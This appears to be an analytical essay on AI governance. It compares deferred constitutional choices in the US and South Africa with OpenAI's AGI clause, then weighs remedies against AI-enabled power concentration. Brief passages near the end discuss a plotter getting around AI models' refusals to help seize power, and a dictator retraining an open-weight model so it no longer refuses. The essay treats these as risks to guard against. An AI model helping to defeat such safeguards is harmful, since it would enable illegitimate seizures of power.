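The drafters of the US Constitution did not let Congress ban the import of enslaved people before 1808, or let anyone amend that clause any earlier. According to Ginsburg and Dixon, southern delegates got this 20-year delay in return for letting Congress regulate trade by a simple majority instead of two thirds. Some historians think the southerners expected settlers to fill the southwest and give them control of Congress by the time the clause expired, but settlers went to the northwest instead.

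Another clause protected slaveholders from the full effect of this mistake. It counted three fifths of the enslaved population when allocating seats in the House of Representatives, and therefore also electoral votes for president. After the 1790 census a state received one seat for every 33,000 people counted, so 55,000 enslaved people, counted as 33,000, gave slaveholders one more seat. The country's nearly 700,000 enslaved people accounted for about 13 of the 105 seats. In 1800 Thomas Jefferson, a slaveholder from Virginia, beat John Adams by eight electoral votes, and would probably have lost without this rule.

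In 1793 Eli Whitney built a cotton gin, a machine that separated cotton fibre from its seeds and made the crop profitable across much of the South. The harvest rose from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to nearly 180,000 in 1810, and the enslaved population rose to about 1.2 million. By then the three-fifths clause, which counted three-fifths of enslaved people when dividing House seats among the states, gave slaveholders about 20 extra seats. Because the House had grown to 182 seats, their extra share fell slightly, from 12% to 11%. The clause thus kept slaveholders' power roughly steady while the free population of the North grew, and the gin gave them a much stronger reason to use that power to protect slavery. Kentucky and Tennessee also joined the Union as slave states in these years, adding four senators.

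Congress banned the import of enslaved people as soon as the Constitution allowed. The House passed the ban by 113 votes to 5, Jefferson signed it in March 1807, and it took effect on 1 January 1808. Many slaveholders lost nothing by it, because planters in Virginia and Maryland had more enslaved workers than they needed and could sell them to cotton growers at better prices once imports stopped. Slaveholders also feared that new arrivals would revolt, as enslaved people in Haiti had done. South Carolina, which wanted the imports, reopened its ports to the trade in 1803 and brought in about 40,000 people before the ban took effect.

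Congress made the choice, as intended, and decided as the slave trade's opponents had hoped, but slavery still grew. The enslaved population reached almost 4 million by 1860, and owners and traders moved about a million enslaved people from the older states to the cotton fields. Ginsburg and Dixon note that many of the framers had expected the controversy over slavery to fade before the 20 years were up. It became fiercer instead because the value of enslaved labour had risen. Slaveholders held the presidency for about 50 of the 72 years before the Civil War.

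Giving digital minds the vote could have a similar effect if their owners controlled how they voted, because the owners have the most to lose from giving those minds rights and would gain influence with each new copy.

### South Africa's two-stage constitution

By 1993 South Africa's white minority government and the African National Congress (ANC) had agreed to end apartheid but still disagreed about who should write the new constitution. The ANC insisted that only an elected assembly could do it. The governing National Party knew it would lose an election and wanted guarantees first. They settled on an interim constitution that left the final one to the parliament elected in April 1994 but limited what that parliament could do.

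The two houses would sit together as a Constitutional Assembly of 490 members and would have two years to approve a text by a two-thirds majority. If they failed, voters could approve one in a referendum by a 60% majority. The text had to comply with 34 principles attached to the interim constitution, on matters such as fundamental rights, independent courts and the powers of the provinces. A new Constitutional Court would check that it did. The interim constitution also guaranteed the larger parties a place in a coalition government for five years.

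Everybody could foresee who would hold power when South Africa's final constitution came due. The ANC won 63% of the vote and 312 of the 490 seats in the Constitutional Assembly. That was 15 short of two thirds, so it needed votes from other parties or a referendum to pass a constitution. The Assembly approved one by 421 votes to 2 in May 1996, just before its deadline. In September the Constitutional Court refused to certify it because, among other faults, it gave the provinces substantially less power than the agreed principles required and shielded a labour law from constitutional review. The Assembly amended the text within five weeks, and the court approved it in December.

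The country's most powerful party had accepted a defeat in a court that had opened only the year before. The ANC could have ignored the ruling, but it needed investors, as well as the army and civil service, which white officials still largely ran. Breaking the agreement would have endangered the settlement that had put it in government. The two rounds of negotiation were also close enough together that the balance of power hardly changed between them, and some of the same people, including the ANC's Cyril Ramaphosa, led both.

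The final constitution also deferred choices about land reform, and this deferral has kept less closely to its original purpose. The National Party had wanted owners to receive market prices for any land the state took, while an important faction of the ANC had wanted extensive redistribution. By 1996 the drafters also worried about food supplies and exports. They required the state to take "reasonable legislative and other measures" to widen access to land and left the method to parliament. Ginsburg and Dixon describe how the government later shifted its grants from poor individuals towards larger groups and black entrepreneurs. They count this as useful flexibility, but many supporters of land reform objected. The decision-maker had not changed, but the people who would gain most from redistribution had less influence over the details than they had had over the principle.

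### OpenAI and the arrival of AGI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit board's control and took a large investment from Microsoft. The board kept the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology from before that point, so a handful of directors would decide when the company's largest investor lost access to its most valuable technology.

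The board's authority collapsed before any such decision came up. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned four days later, after investors applied heavy pressure and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review concluded that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not over AI safety. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but he had the support of what amounted to the winning coalition.

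The test for AGI was changing too. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that the two companies agreed to a financial test in 2023. They would treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its public mission as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end when the panel confirmed AGI, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI stood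 to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so it made sense to leave the decision to outsiders.

The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that their definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. On 27 April they agreed that OpenAI would make its payments through 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technology could do. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Nobody overruled the panel, but the two companies, which had money at stake, preferred predictable terms and could change the contract without asking anyone who might have spoken for the rest of humanity.

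The Foundation's control of the company has lasted longer, at least on paper, partly because the attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in it. The restructuring went ahead after nearly a year of talks with them. Under the agreement OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that this control would survive even if the Foundation sold its 26% stake. Its power to dismiss directors is weaker because it shares that power with others, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain.

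According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own rules would allow it, and the company's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. But at the time of the restructure, the Foundation and the company had almost the same directors. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, did not also sit on the company's board.

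As of December 2026, those two seem to be Zico Kolter, the chair, and Paul Christiano, who proposed decoupling and joined in September. Christiano attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that AI might cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control very soon, and that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. His temperament is about as close to that of the imagined deliberators as a company director's is likely to be.

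He would mostly have to act by objecting, however. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can then intervene. Its members would be opposing a chief executive whose staff have already forced one board to take him back. New shareholders may add to the pressure. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing but had not settled on a date. Anthropic's arrangements leave a similar gap. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that its board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

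### What kept a choice with its intended decider

| Case | Deferred choice | Intended decider | Who held power at the due date | What they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Land and the form of the state | Elected assembly | Bolsheviks, with 24% of the seats | Peasant control of land at first, and no further role for the Assembly |
| United States | Whether to ban slave imports | Congress | Congress, with slaveholders over-represented | A ban on imports, while slavery expanded |
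| South Africa | The final constitution | Elected assembly bound by principles | The same assembly, with the ANC holding 64% of the seats | A constitution that the court approved |
| OpenAI | When AGI had arrived | Nonprofit board, later with an expert panel | OpenAI's management and Microsoft | To stop making payments depend on the answer |

Whether a choice stayed with its intended decider depended on more than legal wording. Russia's Assembly had a popular mandate and OpenAI's board did not, but both lost control. In South Africa, the choice stayed with its intended decider because the strongest party would have lost more by breaking the agreement than by obeying it. In the United States, the strongest interests were content with the answer Congress was likely to give. The Bolsheviks would have had to hand over the government to people who had just beaten them in an election.

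Outside enforcement helped when the enforcer was independent of the people it restrained. South Africa's court could reject the Assembly's text, and the state attorneys general could object to OpenAI's restructuring. Only the two companies that signed the AGI clause could enforce it, and a promise to leave a choice to humanity is easy to cancel if nobody outside the contract has standing to enforce it.

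The type of trigger also mattered. The American and South African deadlines were fixed in advance, and the decisions came on time. Russia's government postponed its date, and the coup happened between the old date and the new one. OpenAI's decision was due when a certain event occurred, and somebody had to judge whether it had. The companies could therefore redefine the event, assign the judgement to new people and finally make the event irrelevant. Many proposals for AI have this kind of trigger. Under Ord's plan, for example, somebody would have to judge that humanity had reached existential security before the long reflection could begin. The people with the most to gain from an early or a late answer would try to influence that judgement.

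Long waits are also riskier than short ones. If the intended decider had a 5% chance of losing control each year, it would have an 86% chance of still being in charge after three years, 36% after 20 years, and less than 1% after a century. The real risk probably isn't constant, since settled institutions gain loyalty with age, but the South African negotiators had to protect their arrangement for only about three years. In *Living to Fight Another Day*, Dixon and Issacharoff (2016) found that courts in some of the most successful constitutional systems of recent years had postponed difficult rulings. They also warn that delay may only postpone a conflict that was bound to happen. Delay works better when the intended decider grows stronger over time, but between 1787 and 1808 supporters of slavery gained stronger reasons to keep it.

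Four cases can't show how often deferral works. Even if they were a random sample, with two deciders out of four keeping their choice, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. They are not random, because writers are more likely to remember a dissolved parliament than an electoral law that passed quietly 17 years late. They also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. For example, Russia was losing a world war, and a contract between two companies is much easier to change than a constitution. The OpenAI case is also unfinished, since its safety committee may yet use its powers. The 981 constitutions are a much better sample, but Ginsburg and Dixon measured whether the constitutions survived, not how often the named legislature made the deferred choice. Counting that would give premise 1 a proper base rate, though mostly for low-stakes subjects such as judges' retirement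 ages.

Even a good base rate from the past might make us too optimistic about AI. A party in the ANC's position would have less to lose by ignoring the court if machines could replace its soldiers and officials.

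## Changing who will decide, and when to decide now

South Africa's court could overrule the country's strongest party partly because that party still depended on other people. Reformers who want good decision-makers to handle AI choices can try to preserve that kind of dependence. They can also change who competes for power, what helps them win, or how much the winner gets. Most of these remedies are only proposals, and the ones in effect in 2026 are voluntary.

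### Who can enter

A lottery removes selection, because no trait makes anyone more likely to win. Ancient Athens filled its council of 500 by lot, for one-year terms, but elected its generals. In 2016 Ireland recruited 99 citizens at random to consider, among other things, the constitution's ban on abortion. They recommended changing it, and in 2018 voters repealed the ban by 66% to 34%. But parliament could have ignored their advice, so elected politicians kept the power.

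Choosing a parliament by lot would remove any excess of ruthlessness among its members, but it would also remove the advantage in reasoning that Sweden's elected members have. Some excess ruthlessness could return if people may decline to serve. Suppose a fifth of those invited accept, and willingness to accept correlates at 0.2 with ruthlessness. The members would average 0.28 SD above the population in ruthlessness, compared with 0.65 for the winner of a contest among 1,000 people at the same correlation. Compulsory service, as on juries, would remove most of this excess.

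The leaders of a company or a state seem unlikely to hand their powers to such an assembly, since they competed hard to get them. Many deferred choices come due when somebody judges that an event has happened, as with OpenAI's clause on AGI, and a lottery might work better for choosing who makes that judgment. If a new panel were drawn for each question, with experts to advise it, its members would be hard to bribe or flatter in advance because nobody could know who they would be.

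### What wins

Shared safety rules reduce the reward for carelessness. In the earlier example, a careless team that gave up 0.2 of its score for safety won 82% of races against one that gave up 0.6. If a rule made every team give up at least 0.4, the careless team would win 68%. A minimum of 0.6 would give both teams an equal chance of winning.

Teams may cheat, so the rule needs evaluators to check compliance. Suppose the minimum is 0.6 and one team secretly gives up only 0.2, but evaluators sometimes catch it and disqualify it. The team would win 82% of races if it were never caught, compared with 50% if it complied. Cheating no longer improves its chances once evaluators catch about two in five cheats. But if evaluators can only report cheating and not disqualify the team, it would still win 82% of races even if they caught it every time, unless bad publicity slowed it down.

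In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, though Mowshowitz says they have not yet fully kept those promises. Inside access can let evaluators learn things that a company would never publish, but it gives them no power to stop a training run, and a company that can withdraw access has some influence over how harshly they report. To block a model, outsiders would need a law like the one Amodei proposes.

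The US government's arrangements have similar gaps. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government had not published the framework for these reviews by 9 September, when *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged Trump to release it. While the rules stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews treat competitors equally. The government also gets to use powerful systems before anyone else outside the company, a mild form of the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues.

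On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*. The accord adds inspectors to the race described above but no way to disqualify a company, and it leaves out every Chinese developer. It could still matter if judges, insurers or large customers treat its controls as the minimum for a careful company.

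### How much the winner gets

Rivals have less reason to cut corners if losing would harm them less. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise, before either knows who will win, to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence. They think a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more to a government than a 20% chance of having everything.

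Suppose each doubling of a country's share brings the same satisfaction, and a country that loses the race keeps 1%. A guaranteed 20% is 4.3 doublings above the loser's share. Winning everything is 6.6 doublings above it, so a 20% chance of winning everything is worth only 1.3. The country should therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 2.5% to that chance.

The more confident a country is of winning, the larger the share it should demand. A country that gives itself a 65% chance should hold out for at least 20%, and one that gives itself 90% should hold out for 63%. A country certain to win has no reason to share at all. Two rivals could still agree on an equal split if each thought it had a 70% chance, because racing would then be worth only a 25% share to each. Both estimates can't be right, but such beliefs are common enough before wars. Both rivals would refuse an equal split once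 each put its own chance above 85%, so overconfidence like that of the Essex volunteers could prevent a deal.

This reasoning doesn't apply to people who value resources in direct proportion to the amount, since to them a 20% chance of everything is exactly as good as a guaranteed 20%. They would share only to avoid losses from the race itself. This makes them poor partners for this kind of agreement, and they would also be ungenerous if they ruled.

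The same opportunity exists inside a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that control, those people will work harder to keep that option open.

Agreements made before anyone knows who will win still need a way to hold the winner to them. Assadi collects several ideas, including having countries deposit large sums that they would forfeit by breaking a treaty, though money would hardly restrain a country that had just won everything. Countries might also build robots together to enforce the treaty, if each could be sure that the other had not tampered with them. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks harmless but isn't, suggests how hard it would be to rule out tampering. Contestants had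 to write software for checking that a country was dismantling nuclear warheads. The winning program could mistake an object with very little fissile material for a warhead, so a country could get credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

Sharing some of the power before the race ends is safer. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that democratic allies of the United States build more data centres and take on more of the supply chain for advanced chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already make products in that chain that nobody could replace quickly. If the allies acted early enough, they could refuse to supply a country that was trying to dominate the others.

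### Keeping the contest open

If other people still have the means to resist, they can also stop a leader who pulls ahead from making the lead permanent. Forethought suggests that armies buy AI from several companies, that more than one branch of government supervise it, and that citizens have superintelligent advisers to help them protect their democracy. It also proposes communication tools that a government with advanced AI would find hard to censor.

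Developers have often limited access to their most powerful systems. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and was adding 150 more organisations. Such restrictions, like OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking abilities, give the best tools first to organisations that are already powerful.

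AI systems could refuse to help someone seize power. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), that describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. The document counts a takeover by Anthropic or its employees among the worst possible outcomes. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary in the *California Law Review*, quotes the document's instruction that Claude refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If the training works, a ruler who replaced soldiers with Claude would still need consent.

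A thousand soldiers might refuse an order for a thousand different reasons, but whatever persuades or tricks one copy of a model will probably work on the rest. Suppose a plotter has a 10% chance of getting around any one company's safeguards. If the army uses only that company's AI, the plot has a 10% chance of succeeding. If the plot needs AI from three companies, whose safeguards fail independently, the chance falls to 0.1%. *Claude's constitution*, published by Anthropic, says anyone may use its text without permission, so other developers could adopt it. But if they all did, their safeguards might fail together.

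Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution, or train a new model without it. Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is far too early to make the text hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft and public debate has barely begun. He is probably right, but a rule that a company can change restrains its customers and junior staff much more than its leaders. The first aim listed in Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* is not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, so a model that refused an order would presumably still let the company retrain it. A dictator who disliked Claude's refusals could instead download an open-weight model and train it not to refuse.

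Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, think that ordinary democracy and markets will keep the contest for power open better than most special measures. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel began with enormous advantages, but neither dominates its global market today, because competitors found substitutes and governments could break up firms that grew too strong. They also dispute the comparison between AI economies and oil states. The rulers of an oil state own the wells, whereas a government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners to keep producing and paying. If one company owned all the AI, voters could easily take most of its profits, because so few people would lose by it.

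This works as long as a government that loses an election has to leave office. Voters could tax the one rich company because politicians needed their votes and soldiers obeyed the law, and AI threatens both conditions. Goldstein and Salib answer that liberal institutions exist to prevent any one body from becoming dominant, and that no body in history has had uncontested military and economic power. Their argument supports protecting elections, courts and the separation of powers first, but it doesn't show that these institutions would survive an army of machines.

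### The danger in restraining competition

Someone has to enforce shared rules, and whoever is strong enough to enforce them may become the danger. Assadi thinks humanity can avoid a future that competition chooses for it only if at least one of three conditions holds. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that almost nobody wants. Countries could coordinate well enough to ban them without a common government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors. The probability of an evolutionary future is therefore at least

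P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who thinks each condition is 50% likely should put the probability of this outcome at 12.5% or more, leaving aside human extinction and AI takeover. To get below 1%, they would need to think each condition is almost 80% likely. Assadi gives no estimate of his own. He wants to show that only very confident beliefs justify ignoring the possibility.

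The three conditions only give people the chance to choose. Under a world government, its leaders would make the choice, so the contest to lead it would matter more than any previous contest. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world state would have no freer countries to make it look bad or to overtake it. It could stop growing without falling behind, and its officials could easily follow a rule against all change.

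Carlsmith sees the same danger in restraining locust-like values. Restraining them might require banning the creation of certain kinds of minds and limiting space settlement, reproduction, new technology and military power. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who ask for more control imagine the version they would like, and may get a stagnant or tyrannical one. He also doubts that full control is possible, since people compete inside organisations as well as between them. Even in an agency set up to keep out officials who valued power for its own sake, such officials would have an advantage over their colleagues. Carlsmith has a part in the competition he worries about. He told an audience at Yale Law School that he works at Anthropic, one of the leading competitors, and helped write Claude's constitution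 (Carlsmith 2026).

Goldstein and Salib make a similar objection to the long reflection. An economy that grows at 3% a year becomes more than 350 times larger in 200 years. To spend 200 years preparing for changes on that scale, people would first have to prevent growth from causing them. This objection applies less to Ord's version because it would hold back only potentially irreversible steps.

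Narrow agreements need much less power to enforce. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, and moved along by one spot each day. Nobody could gain much by fighting over the best spot, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries have managed something similar with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi thinks such coordination may be a more promising aim than world government. But Alanya's fishers could see one another, and no fisher could use one good season to take over the whole fishery. Rocket launches are visible too, but the prize for breaking an agreement on them would be far greater.

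### When it pays to wait

These remedies take time and may fail, so people who hold power today also have to ask which choices to leave open. A simple model helps, though it is only an illustration and its numbers are invented. Give the result of deciding now a value of 0. With probability q, later holders of power will be as good as the imagined deliberators, and waiting will gain g because they will know more. Otherwise waiting will lose l. Waiting pays when q × g is greater than (1 − q) × l, which means when

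q > l/(g + l).

If g is 10 and l is 30, q has to be above 0.75.

So far the model assumes that later holders of power would always keep an early decision. Suppose instead that good ones would keep it 90% of the time and bad ones 30%, and that overturning it would lead to the same outcome as not deciding early. Deciding now would then give up 90% of the gain from good successors, which is 9, and prevent 30% of the loss from bad ones, which is also 9. The break-even point falls to 0.5. Early decisions become less useful because the successors most likely to keep them are the good ones, who least need to be bound.

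The table gives the lowest q at which waiting pays, with l at 30.

| Gain from waiting (g) | All successors respect the decision equally | Good 90%, bad 30% | Good 90%, bad 5% | Good 30%, bad 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

If bad successors would almost completely ignore an early decision, there is little point in making one unless waiting would bring almost no benefit. The case for deciding now is strongest when the decision would bind bad successors more tightly than good ones. Written promises rarely do this, but physical arrangements sometimes do. If a dozen countries each hold part of the world's advanced computing, a tyrant would have to conquer or bribe them to gather it in one place, while a trustworthy government could ask them to pool it.

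People who hold power now also won contests to get it, so they may decide no better than their successors. If they would choose as badly as bad successors 40% of the time, the break-even point falls from 0.75 to 0.45 in the simple version of the model, where successors respect what they inherit. The best reason to trust an early decision is therefore that today's leaders still need other people's agreement and don't yet know who will win, rather than that they are wiser or kinder than their successors.

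Waiting gains little when good successors would almost certainly make the same choice. It is hard to imagine wise people allowing one person to seize a government, or an owner to make digital minds suffer in order to blackmail those who care about them. Rules against such acts should come early. A bad successor would most want to break these rules, so they need support from arrangements like several AI suppliers and independent courts.

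The rules for AI voters also need an early decision, even if the full political rights of digital minds can wait. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AIs that only do their owners' bidding, capping the total share of AI votes, or limiting how fast AIs may copy themselves. They would put such rules in a constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them. Every party has reason to agree to these rules while nobody knows who could build the largest bloc of AI voters, but once someone has built one, its owner will no longer have that reason.

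At the other extreme are questions such as which moral view should shape distant galaxies. People today know little about the answer and the gain from better judgement could be huge, so in the model even a modest chance of good successors justifies waiting. But this choice stays open only if nobody settles the galaxies first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a ban on settlement probes, which would keep it open. Forethought thinks a new space treaty could require international consent for such launches without much opposition, because few governments expect this to matter soon. Limits on using space resources might take effect only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. That threshold would be easier to check than whether AGI had arrived, though companies would no doubt dispute the figures.

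Improving the procedure for a later decision can be better than deciding early. Suppose q is 0.6, g is 10 and l is 30. Waiting is then worth −6 on average, so it is better to decide now. If reformers could raise q to 0.8, waiting would be worth 2. Replacing leaders takes time, so reform has to start long before a choice comes due. South Africa's negotiators combined the two approaches. They agreed on 34 constitutional principles in advance and left the rest of the constitution to an assembly that they knew voters would elect.

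Some early decisions can expire. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. Forethought says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States, and it recommends the same approach to AI rights and space resources, where people don't yet know what would be right.

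When a rule expires, whoever holds power that day can decide whether to renew it, so whether a rule should have an expiry date depends on what it does. A ruler who wants to keep an expiring emergency power has to win fresh support for it, but a ruler who wants to escape an expiring ban on seizing power only has to block its renewal. The ban should therefore stay in force until a large majority votes to replace it, as Australia's temporary election rules stayed in force until parliament wrote new ones.
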